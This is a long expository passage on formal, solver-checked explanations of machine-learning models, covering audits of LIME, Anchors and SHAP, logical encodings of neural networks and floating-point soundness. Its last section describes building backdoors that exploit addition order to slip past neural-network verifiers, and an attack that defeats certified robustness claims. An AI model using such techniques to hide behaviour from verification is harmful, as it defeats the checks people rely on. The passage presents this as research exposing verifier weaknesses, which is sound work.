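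The solver-based explanation has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Each one limits the score of one rival class. When all six hold, no rival scores above −0.054, while "reptile" scores at least −0.044. The model would therefore classify the animal as a reptile even if it weren't venomous, so the explanation leaves out venom, although it is the only feature the reptile tree tests.

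Ignatiev and his colleagues also use the deletion procedure to repair false explanations. They test the features named in the false explanation last, so that those features are the most likely to be kept. The repair keeps only two of Anchors' four conditions for the pit viper, those on milk and fins. But true explanations aren't always longer. For a bear, "gives milk" is sufficient by itself, because it gives "mammal" a higher score than any other class can reach.

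### An audit on five datasets

In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues checked LIME and Anchors on models of a more realistic size, and Ignatiev's 2020 paper added results for SHAP. They used five public datasets: *adult* (census data for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000), *lending* (whether a loan will turn out bad), *german* (credit risk), and *recidivism* and *compas* (both about whether people will reoffend). They trained a boosted-tree model on 80% of each dataset, with 50 trees for each class and up to three questions in a row in each tree. They then explained the model's output for every distinct case in the data and used a solver to check each explanation against all possible inputs. The table gives the share of explanations that had a counterexample.

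| Dataset | Cases | LIME | Anchors | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 70.7% |
| Lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 17.0% |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 85.9% |
| Compas | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 60.4% |
| German | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 63.0% |

Some of the remaining explanations were true but contained unnecessary conditions. This was the case for every true SHAP explanation on the german data.

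The lengths of the explanations suggest why the lending data stands out. The minimal sufficient reasons for that model averaged only 1.4 conditions, and Anchors' rules averaged 1.3. On the german data, Anchors' rules averaged 2.2 conditions, whereas the minimal sufficient reasons averaged 9.0, and even the shortest possible ones averaged 6.3. Anchors seems to do well when a short true rule exists, and otherwise to return a short rule that is false.

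The comparison is less fair to LIME and SHAP than to Anchors. Anchors returns a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, then this output", which is either true or false. LIME and SHAP return scores for features, and neither method is meant to show that the highest-scoring features guarantee the output. Ignatiev and colleagues had LIME return as many features as there were in a minimal sufficient reason for the same case. Their figures for LIME therefore measure how often someone would be wrong to read its top features as a guarantee.

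The audit also treats all counterexamples alike. A rule with one exception among a million inputs counts as incorrect, just like the rule about the viper, which fails for every ordinary bird.

### Counting the exceptions

A follow-up experiment used *model counting* to measure how often the rules fail. In model counting, a program estimates how many solutions a set of constraints has. Counting the inputs that a rule covers and those on which it is wrong gives its precision without relying on the samples that Anchors drew. The models were binarized neural networks, whose weights take only two values, which makes them easier to describe in logic. Ignatiev reports averages over 300 samples, for rules whose precision Anchors had estimated at about 0.99.

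| Dataset | Anchors' estimate | Count over all inputs | Count near the instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Lending | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Recidivism | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

On the adult data, a rule that was supposed to fail for one covered input in a hundred failed for about one in three. The counts are estimates. With the settings used, the counting program could in theory be off by up to 80% of the true number of solutions, though Ignatiev cites studies in which its errors were far smaller.

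### Should inputs that never occur count?

An obvious reply is that these methods were never claimed to be right about every input. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on Anchors, defines a rule's precision relative to a distribution of inputs and requires only that it be high. LIME is also meant to describe the model only near one instance. The audit, however, counts any combination of feature values, including many that will never occur.

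The zoo model shows that this matters. Anchors' four conditions leave open five of the features the model uses, which gives 32 combinations if we count legs only as "six" or "not six". The model classifies three of these as reptiles, so the rule's precision over all combinations is about 9%. But some of the other 29, such as feathers with no backbone, describe no animal, so the rule misleads no one by failing on them.

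Precision is still well below 0.99 when only inputs close to the one being explained are counted. On the adult and recidivism data, about one nearby input in five is an exception, so distant inputs aren't the whole problem. These counts don't settle the reply's point about impossible inputs, however, because they give every nearby input the same weight, whether it is common, rare or impossible. Anchors instead estimates precision on inputs drawn from a distribution, so both figures could be correct, each for its own set of inputs.

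In one case using real data, the error rate was far lower than one in three. For the farm or fishery worker in the census data of Dasgupta and colleagues, Anchors' looser conditions were wrong about only 5% of the real people they covered, though that is still hundreds of people.

One way to deal with the objection is to tell the solver which inputs are impossible. Siala and colleagues allow for such background knowledge, for example that an unemployed person can't have a salary above $50,000. The solver then excludes any counterexample that breaks the constraint, and the explanation is true of everyone who satisfies it. Somebody has to write the constraints down, though, and Siala and colleagues note that a user may not know all of them.

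### Newer audits

Later checks on neural networks have also found that most of Anchors' rules are not sufficient. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), at most a quarter of the explanations from either Anchors or SIS, another sampling-based method, were sufficient. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) reports that fewer than 20% of Anchors' explanations were sufficient on each benchmark, and that on two benchmarks Anchors gave no explanation for most cases. Both papers propose rival methods, which is a possible source of bias, but anyone can easily confirm a solver's counterexample by running the model on it.

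*Extending XReason* (2025) instead compares feature rankings from a formal method with those from SHAP and LIME. The average correlation is 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is weaker evidence, because an instance can have several sufficient reasons, and a ranking that disagrees with one of them isn't necessarily wrong. In 2026, Rocha Filho and colleagues still cite the older audit, Ignatiev's work from 2019 and 2020, as evidence that such methods can be incorrect.

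Siala and colleagues found a way to catch false explanations without using the model. If a rule for "approve" and a rule for "refuse" can both apply to the same applicant, at least one of them must be false, because a deterministic model gives that applicant only one answer. They repeated the original Anchors experiments on the adult, lending and recidivism data with boosted trees, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks. They then used a solver to search for conflicts among the rules that Anchors produced for each model.

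All twelve combinations of dataset and model had conflicts. Among pairs of rules for different outputs, the share that conflicted ranged from 0.25% for the random forest on the recidivism data to 9.38% for logistic regression on the lending data. These shares aren't error rates, because one false rule can conflict with many others or with none. Siala and colleagues suggest that Anchors explains accurate models better, but accuracy alone can't explain the differences. On the lending data, all four models had test accuracies between 82.5% and 83.6%, yet the share of conflicts ranged from about 1% to over 9%.

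### Ruling out contradictions

Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2022), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, treat the absence of such conflicts as an axiom, a property that any good explainer should have. They study explainers that give reasons for a whole class of outputs, such as all approvals. Their axiom of *coherence* requires that a reason for one class and a reason for another specify different values for at least one feature, so that no input can satisfy both.

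Coherence alone doesn't make explanations true. An explainer of the loan model could give "low income" as the reason for approvals and "high income" as the reason for refusals. These reasons are coherent because they never apply to the same person, but both are false. Amgoud and Ben-Naim therefore combine coherence with two other axioms. *Feasibility* requires each reason to fit at least one input in its class, and *representativity* requires every input in a class to be covered by one of the reasons for that class. The loan explainer fails representativity because "low income" doesn't cover approved applicants with high incomes.

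Together, the three axioms rule out false explanations. Suppose a reason for approval covered someone whom the model refuses. Representativity requires that a reason for refusal cover her too, but coherence forbids reasons for different classes from applying to the same person. If we also require that no reason contain an unnecessary condition, the only explainer that satisfies all the requirements is the one that returns every minimal sufficient reason.

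Explainers that derive minimal reasons from a sample of inputs can give contradictory explanations. Suppose the sample for the loan model contains only our approved applicant and a refused one with a low income, debts and a short time in the job. As far as this sample shows, "high income" is enough for approval and "in debt" is enough for refusal. Someone outside the sample with both a high income and debts would then have to be both approved and refused. Amgoud and Ben-Naim prove that such explainers violate coherence. They treat them as an abstraction of Anchors and LIME, although those two methods explain single instances instead of classes.

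Samples are tempting because they are cheap to check. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, note that the time needed to check a reason against a sample grows only in proportion to the sample's size, whereas checking it against all inputs is intractable in general. They ask what such explainers can still guarantee, and prove that no explainer that works from a sample can meet all of these demands:

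- it always gives an explanation;
- it uses only facts about the instance;
- its explanations never conflict;
- it includes no condition that the sample shows to be unnecessary.

Earlier explainers that avoided conflicts between explanations sometimes had to return no explanation. Amgoud and colleagues present the first explainers that always return an explanation and never return conflicting ones. The tradeoff is that their explanations sometimes include conditions that the sample doesn't require. One of the explainers uses a surrogate model.

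Even these explainers can be wrong about inputs outside the sample. With the same two loan applicants, an explainer could give "high income" as the reason for the approval and "low income" as the reason for the refusal. These reasons never conflict and are right about both applicants. But the earlier counterexample to "high income" still applies, because the model refuses a high-income applicant with debts and a short time in their job.

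### Checking scores

Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2022), in *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, decide what a feature score means by asking what a user would expect. In their example, a woman whose loan application scored 70, five points short of approval, learns that her co-applicant's income counted slightly in her favour. She replaces the co-applicant, a friend who earns $1,000, with her mother, who earns $1,200. The score stays at 70, so she concludes that the explanation was untruthful.

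Their metric, which they call *truthfulness*, automates this test. It raises and lowers each feature slightly and compares the model's output with what the feature's score predicts:

- If the score is positive, the output should rise when the feature rises and fall when it falls.
- If the score is negative, the output should move the opposite way.
- If the score is zero, the output should stay the same, within a small tolerance.

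A score passes only if the output behaves as predicted both when the feature is raised and when it is lowered. In one of their examples, a feature has the value 1 and a score of 0.5, and the model's output is 0.7. Raising the feature to 1.21 raises the output to 0.85, as expected, but lowering it to 0.85 leaves the output unchanged, so the score fails. An explanation's truthfulness is the share of its scores that pass.

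Passing this test is much weaker than having no counterexample. The metric tests only two nearby values of each feature and assumes that the output behaves regularly between them. It changes one feature at a time, so it misses effects that depend on several, and it checks the direction of a score but not its size. It also tests a reading of the scores that may not be the intended one. Mollas and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP doesn't assume that the output rises and falls with a feature, but argue that users will read its scores that way.

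Mollas and colleagues also use the metric to combine several methods. For each feature, they choose among the scores that passed, or assign a score of zero if none did. This can introduce a new error, because a user will take a zero to mean that the output doesn't change with the feature.

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva raised a more basic problem with Shapley scores in 2023. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it appears in at least one minimal sufficient reason for that prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. They proved that for some classifiers, exact Shapley scores give an irrelevant feature more importance than a relevant one. Poor sampling can't be the cause, because the scores are exact.

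For example, suppose a bank adds a surcharge to its interest rate. Everyone with a high income pays one percentage point. People with low incomes pay four points if they have debt and nothing if they don't. If an applicant has a high income and no debt, her income alone guarantees that she pays one point, so her lack of debt is irrelevant.

If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average surcharge is 1.5 points. We get the Shapley scores by revealing her two facts in both orders and averaging the changes each fact makes.

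| Order | Change from "high income" | Change from "no debt" |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 1.5 → 1, or −0.5 | 1 → 1, or 0 |
| Debt first | 0.5 → 1, or +0.5 | 1.5 → 0.5, or −1 |
| Average | **0** | **−0.5** |

The SHAP scores give her income no importance and attribute the whole difference from the average to her lack of debt. They are correct as averages over the orders, but an applicant who saw them would probably conclude that taking on debt would raise her surcharge, when the surcharge would stay at one point.

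## Can a neural network be described completely in logic?

A solver can check an explanation only if someone has first written the model as constraints. This is straightforward for a decision tree, which consists of yes-or-no tests, but a neural network consists of arithmetic. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the total. Someone who doubts that logic can describe such a network may mean that no exact description exists, that no program can answer questions about the description, or that the description is too large to use.

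Every network that runs on a computer has an exact description. Whether a program can answer every question about the network depends on the activation function, and on whether the inputs are real numbers or the finitely many numbers that a computer can store. The most serious obstacle in practice is size, which has limited proved explanations to fairly small networks.

### Translating a ReLU network

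One of the most common activation functions is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which passes on positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero:

*ReLU(z) = max(0, z)*

Its graph is made of two straight lines, so logic can describe it with two cases. The loan model, which approves anyone with at least two of three favourable facts, needs only one such unit. Let *x₁* stand for income, *x₂* for freedom from debt and *x₃* for length of employment, and let each take any value from 0 (unfavourable) to 1 (favourable). The network computes

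*s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1)*

and approves the loan if *s* is at least 1. When all three inputs are 0 or 1, it gives the same answers as the eight-row table. But it also accepts values in between, such as a middling income of 0.6, so it has infinitely many possible inputs and no table can list them.

If we write *z* for the total *x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1*, the whole network becomes this statement:

*(z ≥ 0 and s = z) or (z < 0 and s = 0)*

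Our approved applicant has *x₁ = 1*, *x₂ = 1* and *x₃ = 0*. To check "high income and no debt", the solver fixes *x₁* and *x₂* at 1 and searches for a value of *x₃* that leads to a refusal (*s* < 1). The total is *1 + x₃*, which is at least 1. This rules out the case with *z* < 0, so *s* equals *1 + x₃* and can't be below 1. There is no counterexample, so the explanation is true for all of the infinitely many values of *x₃*.

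For "high income" alone, the solver fixes only *x₁*. The total is then *x₂ + x₃*, and setting both to 0 gives *s* = 0, which is a refusal. This is the counterexample from the table, the applicant with debts and a short time in the job.

The same translation works for larger networks, one unit at a time. Solvers for *mixed integer linear programming*, which handle linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, need the two cases in a slightly different form. Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha (2025), in *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability*, use two such forms to compute minimal sufficient reasons. One of them adds a variable *a* for each unit, which must be 0 or 1, and uses the smallest and largest totals the unit can receive. In the loan network, *z* ranges from −1 to 2, and the constraints are:

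- *s ≥ 0* and *s ≥ z*
- *s ≤ z + (1 − a)*
- *s ≤ 2a*

If *a* is 1, the first two lines force *s* to equal *z*. If *a* is 0, the first and last lines force *s* to be 0. The constraints therefore allow exactly the same values as the two cases.

The other form uses more variables and states the cases as implications. Carvalho and colleagues compared the two forms on networks with two layers and tens of neurons. The more compact form took up to 18% less time to build, but the solver computed explanations about equally fast with either.

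Each unit adds a choice between two cases, so a network with 20 units has up to about a million combinations, and one with 300 can have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Solvers avoid checking most of them, because fixing some of the inputs often leaves a unit only one possible case, as in the check of "high income and no debt". But they aren't guaranteed to avoid this work every time. Finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is *NP-complete*, which means that a counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

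### Replacing the ReLU with a sigmoid

Many networks use curved activation functions. The sigmoid, for example, rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

*σ(z) = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ)*

If the loan network used a sigmoid instead of its ReLU, the bank would also have to lower the threshold, because a sigmoid never reaches 1. A threshold of 0.73 would give the same decisions as before on the eight yes-or-no inputs, since σ(0) is 0.5 and σ(1) is about 0.7311.

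An exact description still exists, and it is short:

*(eᶻ + 1) · s = eᶻ*

It is also easy to use for this network. The sigmoid always rises, so *s* is at least 0.73 exactly when *z* is at least about 0.995, and the solver can work with *z* alone. A deeper network adds the outputs of many sigmoids and feeds the sums into further sigmoids, so this shortcut no longer works and the solver has to reason about exponentials.

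The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a program can decide the truth of any statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. He then asked whether a program could still do this with the exponential function added, a question that has been open since the 1950s. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that such a program exists if and only if a program exists that can settle every search for a counterexample in neural networks with a certain mix of activation functions.

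One direction of the proof is simple. Anyone who had Tarski's program could rewrite each sigmoid as the equation above and give it the result. The other direction is more surprising, because the constraints of a network only add numbers and multiply them by fixed weights, whereas Tarski's statements can multiply any two variables. Isac and colleagues get round this by building a logarithm out of activation functions. They use the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh, a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1) and a rarer function called NLReLU, which is *ln(ReLU(x) + 1)*. For any *x* between 0 and 1,

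*σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln(x)*

where σ⁻¹ and tanh⁻¹ run the two curves backwards. Written out as logarithms, the three terms on the left cancel except for ln(*x*). Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, since ln(*ab*) = ln(*a*) + ln(*b*), so the network's constraints can now express products. With products and logarithms, they can also express a restricted version of the exponential function, and earlier work by Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie shows that deciding statements about this version would be enough to answer Tarski's question.

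The second direction depends on NLReLU, which few networks use. For ordinary sigmoid networks, the result therefore shows only that the problem is no harder than Tarski's, and it could be easier. Isac and colleagues hope to prove the second direction without NLReLU.

There is also some reason to think the answer is yes. In *Verisig*, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) point out that questions about sigmoid networks are decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory about exponentials, is true. They also prove, without the conjecture, that these questions are decidable for networks with one hidden layer if each input has a fixed range and certain exponentials are rational. The loan network doesn't meet the last condition, because its bias is −1 and *e⁻¹* is irrational, but it is so simple that questions about it are decidable without the theorem.

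A particular explanation can be proved even when it is an open problem whether a single program can settle every case. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* gives proved explanations for an image classifier with seven layers of 200 sigmoids each. Its verifier, a solver specialised for networks, calculates a range that is certain to contain each unit's output. If the range for the winning class lies entirely above the ranges for the others, the explanation has no counterexample. If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive and the verifier has to use a more precise method.

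### Deciding up to a stated error

Exact answers may not always be available, so Ivanov and colleagues use *δ-decidability*. A question is δ-decidable if a program can always settle it once every constraint is loosened by a small amount δ, which the user chooses in advance. They show that questions about sigmoid networks are δ-decidable.

In the sigmoid loan network, a counterexample to "high income and no debt" would be a value of *x₃* that makes *s* less than 0.73. The loosened question asks whether *s* can be less than 0.73 + δ. With *x₁* and *x₂* fixed at 1, the lowest possible value of *s* is σ(1), about 0.7311. The answer therefore depends on δ:

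- If δ is 0.0001, *s* would have to be below 0.7301, which is impossible. Even the loosened question has no solution, so the original has none either, and the explanation is true.
- If δ is 0.01, *s* only has to be below 0.74, and *x₃* = 0 achieves that. The program reports a possible counterexample, but the network actually approves this applicant.

The error therefore affects only the answer "possible counterexample", which may be a false alarm. The user can check the counterexample by running the network on it, or try again with a smaller δ. The answer "no counterexample" proves that the explanation is exactly true of the equations.

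A smaller δ doesn't always help. If the bank had set its threshold at exactly σ(1), "high income and no debt" would still be true, but the lowest value of *s* would equal the threshold, so every positive δ would produce a false alarm. The method fails only when an explanation covers an input that lies exactly on the boundary between two outputs.

Allowing an error tolerance also limits how hard the problem can be. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that, with a tolerance, a standard form of the problem is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks. They also show how to convert other questions about a network into this form by adding a few units to the network. A user who accepts false alarms faces a sigmoid problem of the same general difficulty as the exact problem for ReLUs.

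### A network on a computer has finitely many inputs

Tarski's problem concerns real numbers, but a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. If the loan network runs with 32-bit numbers, its three inputs take up 96 bits, which have 2⁹⁶ possible patterns, or about 8 × 10²⁸. For each pattern the program returns "approve" or "refuse", so it computes a Boolean function, which takes yes-or-no values and returns a yes-or-no value. Every such function can be written as a formula that uses only "and", "or" and "not".

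This argument applies to any deterministic network on any digital computer, whatever its activation functions. It shows that every such network has an exact logical description, and that every question about sufficient reasons is decidable in principle, because a program could try all the inputs. The description includes the rounding errors that the real-number equations leave out. But trying all the inputs of the loan network at a billion a second would take about 2.5 trillion years.

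A formula can describe a network without listing every input. In *Descriptive Complexity for Neural Networks via Boolean Networks* (2024), Veeti Ahvonen, Damian Heiman and Antti Kuusisto translate networks that use floating-point numbers, the usual format for arithmetic on computers, into systems of Boolean rules that update a set of bits in rounds. The size of the rule system grows only polynomially with the size of the network, which avoids the rapid growth of a full table. The translation also works in reverse, from rules to networks.

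In a related paper on recurrent graph neural networks, which pass messages along the links of a graph, the same researchers and Carsten Lutz found that a logic with finite sets of rules exactly matches the networks when they use floating-point numbers, but that the matching logic has to allow infinitely long formulas when they use real numbers. The claim that logic can't describe a numerical model in finite terms may therefore be true of an idealised version with real numbers but false of the actual program, which uses floating-point numbers.

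Questions about a finite network are decidable, but they can still be hard to answer. Isac and colleagues cite a result on quantised networks, which store their numbers in very few bits to save memory. Answering questions that refer to individual bits in these networks is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time, and it is believed to be harder than the NP-complete problems. A finite network can therefore be harder to analyse than its idealised version with real numbers.

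### Why a complete description may explain nothing

A formula produced by such a translation restates the network's computation in another notation, with rules for the bits of every unit. It is perfectly sound and complete in Kulesza and colleagues' terms, but an applicant who received it instead of a refusal letter would still not know why the bank refused her.

The loan network is an exception, because a complete description of its approvals fits on one line: *x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2*. This is also more informative than "high income and no debt", which leaves out approved applicants with a low income. In *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues call any condition on the inputs that guarantees the output a *space explanation*. Sufficient reasons are a special case that can only fix features at the instance's values.

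They illustrate the difference with a network that has three inputs between 0 and 4 and classifies the input (1, 1, 3). Three true explanations of its answer are:

- *x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3*, a minimal sufficient reason. The inputs it covers form a line.
- *x₁ is between 1 and 4, and x₃ is between 3 and 4*. The inputs it covers form a box.
- *x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4*. The inputs it covers form a prism that contains the box.

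The last explanation covers the most inputs and also shows that a high value of one feature can make up for a low value of the other. With only three inputs, it is still easy to read. In networks with more features, the general formulas can combine many inequalities, each with many terms. Kolárik and colleagues accept that greater coverage often makes an explanation harder to read. They suggest drawing slices of the covered region, for example by plotting age against cholesterol for a model of heart-attack risk, though a slice shows little about the features it leaves out.

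A complete description is therefore most useful to the solver, whereas people need a short statement that follows from it.

### The difficulty of finding short reasons

Finding a short statement is harder than checking one. Pablo Barceló, Mikaël Monet and colleagues compared several types of model with yes-or-no features in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). For a model with a single unit, like the loan network, a program can find the smallest sufficient reason quickly. It ranks the features by how far changing each one could push the model toward the opposite result, then holds them fixed in that order, starting with the largest effect, until changing the rest can't alter the result.

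In networks with several layers, the features interact and this ranking no longer works. To decide whether there is a sufficient reason with at most ten features, a program has to search through the possible sets of ten and rule out every counterexample for each set. Ruling them out for a single set is already a hard problem. Barceló and colleagues prove that the combined problem belongs to a level of difficulty above NP. Even if someone guessed the right set, there is no known quick way to confirm that it works.

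Most researchers therefore settle for a minimal reason, which the deletion procedure finds with one solver query per feature, or 784 queries for a small image of a handwritten digit. These are worst-case results, and real networks may be easier, so the practical limits have to be found by experiment.

### Verifying a network and explaining it

Reports of how far these methods scale can mislead, because they often concern verification. A verifier usually answers one question about a network, such as whether any small change to a particular picture would change its class. Bassan reports in the lecture slides *Formal XAI* that verifiers could handle fewer than 100 neurons in 2017 and about ten million in 2023 to 2025, still too few for state-of-the-art models.

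Finding an explanation takes many such questions, and they get harder as the procedure goes on. Each feature the procedure removes from the explanation is free to vary in all later questions, so the verifier has a larger set of inputs to check each time. A network can therefore be too large to explain even when it is small enough to verify.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* saves time by analysing a smaller version of the network. It merges neurons that behave alike and replaces each exact output with a range wide enough to cover the error from merging. Any set of features that guarantees the smaller network's answer also guarantees the original's, but the reverse doesn't hold. In a simplified example from the paper, one feature is enough to guarantee the original network's answer. In the merged network, the winning class scores between 17 and 59 and its rival between 4 and 28, so the ranges overlap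 and the guarantee can't be proved. Splitting some of the merged neurons again narrows the ranges to 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which proves that the feature is sufficient. On three sets of images, this approach took between 36% and 56% less time than working on the full network throughout.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) saves time by freeing many features at once. This is risky because features that are safe to free one at a time may not be safe to free together. For the loan applicant with all three facts in her favour, any one fact can change without affecting the approval, but if two change, the model refuses her. FAME avoids this mistake by setting a budget for how much the freed features can lower the total. Her inputs add up to 3 and approval requires 2, so her budget is 1. Changing any one fact can lower her total by up to 1, so FAME can free only one feature. For a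 real network, FAME calculates upper limits on these reductions. The limits are often too high, so it may keep features that an exact method would remove, but the explanation is still sufficient.

### The largest networks with proved explanations

The two papers tested their methods on handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10). The explanation of a picture is a set of pixels. The proofs allow each of the other pixels to differ from the original picture only by a small amount.

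| Source | Network | Largest change | Average time | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Explaining, Fast and Slow* | digits, fully connected | 0.01 | 2 minutes | yes |
| *Explaining, Fast and Slow* | objects, convolutional | 0.001 | 20 minutes | yes |
| *Explaining, Fast and Slow* | traffic signs, convolutional | 0.01 | 2.8 hours | yes |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | digits, convolutional | 0.05 | 34 seconds | yes |
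| Boumazouza and colleagues | traffic signs, convolutional | 0.01 | 2.3 minutes | yes |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | objects, ResNet-2B | 0.008 | 32 minutes | no |

The times aren't a fair comparison of the two methods, because the networks differ. For example, the traffic-sign network of Boumazouza and colleagues is much smaller than the one in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* and distinguishes 10 kinds of sign instead of 43.

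ResNet-2B, the most complex network in the table, has a few thousand units and some connections that skip layers. It comes from a competition for verifiers, but when Boumazouza and colleagues tried to explain its answers with an exact method, the program consistently ran out of time or memory. FAME finished on every picture they gave it. One pass freed only five or six of the 1,024 pixels on average, because its limits were too loose. Repeated passes with tighter limits freed about 476. The resulting explanations are proved sufficient, but they contain more than half of the picture and may include unnecessary pixels.

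The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how difficult it is to prove things about it. Judging by the layer sizes in the two papers, the object classifier in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* has far more weights than ResNet-2B, but its proofs allow changes only about an eighth as large. The researchers chose that limit because the network was easily disturbed.

These limits on the changes greatly reduce what the explanations cover. Image files usually store brightness in 256 steps, so a change of 0.01 is about two and a half steps, and a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a step. If the pictures come from ordinary image files, an explanation limited to changes of 0.001 covers no stored picture except the instance itself. The proof is valid, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's objection to regions with a single point applies to it.

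A narrow region can also change what an explanation means. If each input of the loan network can move by only 0.01, the applicant with all three facts in her favour always keeps her approval, since her total can't fall below 2.97. Her minimal sufficient reason is then the empty set. This explanation is true, since none of her facts needs to stay fixed within the region, but she would learn nothing from it about why she got the loan.

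None of the networks in the table is a transformer, the design behind large language models. Transformers are harder to translate because they multiply computed values by one another and use exponentials to set how much weight each part of the input gets, so linear constraints with cases don't describe them exactly. Boumazouza and colleagues believe that theirs are the first formal explanations for a network as complex as ResNet-2B. If they are right, probably nobody had proved minimal explanations for a transformer of practical size by March 2026. Bassan describes experiments on larger images and on two language datasets, but in these the network learns to pick out its own sufficient features, through training that rewards sets that seem sufficient without proving that they are.

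## Does a proof about the equations hold for the program that runs?

Proofs about neural networks usually concern their equations, which use real numbers. The program that makes the decisions uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so it must round most of its results. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates this with a format that keeps three significant digits. The sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but this format stores it as 1,250.

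Because of rounding, the order of addition can change a decision. Suppose a bank gives an applicant 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points for three features and approves only applicants whose total is above 0.6. Her exact total is 0.6, so the rule refuses her. A program that uses double precision, a common 64-bit format with about 16 decimal digits, can approve or refuse her depending on the order in which it adds the points.

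| Order of addition | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 | 0.6000000000000001 | approve |
| 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) | 0.6 | refuse |

An explanation that lists every fact about the applicant, and so covers only her, can still be false of the program. For example, "refused because her scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3" is true of the equations but false of a program that adds from left to right.

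Rounding can also falsify general statements about a model. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes *x / (|x| + 1)*. In the equations, its output always rises with *x*. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994, because the computer rounds the denominator up. A statement such as "a higher income never lowers the score" could therefore be true of a network's equations but false of the program.

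The loan network avoids these problems as long as its inputs are all 0 or 1, because computers add small whole numbers exactly. Most networks have fractional weights, so they don't have this protection.

### Counterexamples to proved claims

Most research on this problem concerns *robustness*, the claim that no small change to an input changes its class. Proofs of sufficient reasons rely on similar claims, so rounding can undermine them too.

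Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, gave an early demonstration. They attacked MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed integer linear programming, using one network for handwritten digits and another for small photographs. They started with pictures that the verifier had certified as robust, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They dimmed the picture until the verifier could only just certify it.
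2. They used the verifier to find the permitted variation of the picture that came closest to changing class.
3. They made tiny random changes to this variation until rounding pushed it into another class.

They tried this on 32 pictures for each network, with five ways of computing the network's convolutions, the layers that scan a picture with small filters. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a counterexample to a claim the verifier had certified. Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, failed most often, in 32 of its 64 cases. Each of the other four also failed at least once on each network.

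Jia and Rinard deliberately moved their pictures to the edge of what the verifier could certify, so these failures don't show that ordinary pictures are at risk. CROWN, a verifier that overestimates how much a network's output can vary, didn't certify any of the dimmed digits. But it too certified a false claim when Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves.

### Why the equations are the wrong target

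Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a more precise verifier wouldn't solve the problem, because even one with perfect arithmetic would prove something only about the equations. They call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its guarantees hold for the equations and *practically sound* if they hold for the program in use.

In their definition, a deployed network depends on its weights and its *deployment environment*, which includes the number format, hardware, software and order of operations. If the order can vary between runs, the network has a set of possible outputs for each input, and a guarantee must hold for all of them. An explanation must also hold for all of them to be truthful.

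Many verifiers use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range and rounds the ends outward so that the exact result always lies inside. This makes them theoretically sound, but the range can still exclude the result that the program returns. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, because the format has no odd numbers above 2⁵³. A verifier that adds 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ from left to right rounds nothing, so its range contains only the exact answer, 2⁵³ + 2. A program that adds the same numbers starting with 2⁵³ loses each 1 and returns 2⁵³, which is outside that range.

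Szász and colleagues used such sums to build *backdoors*, hidden parts of a network that change its behaviour under certain conditions. They gave a digit classifier an extra unit whose output depends on how the computer does its arithmetic. In the version that was hardest for verifiers, the unit computes the sum of 512 ones, plus 2⁵³, minus 2⁵³. If the program adds from left to right, the result is 512 and the network behaves normally. If it starts with 2⁵³, the ones are all lost to rounding and the result is 0, which activates the backdoor.

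They tested eight verifiers on this backdoor, on two easier ones that also depend on the order of addition, and on one that depends on the number format. They counted a verifier as finding a backdoor if it refused to certify any of 100 test pictures.

| Verifiers | Number format | Order (easy) | Order (medium) | Order (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
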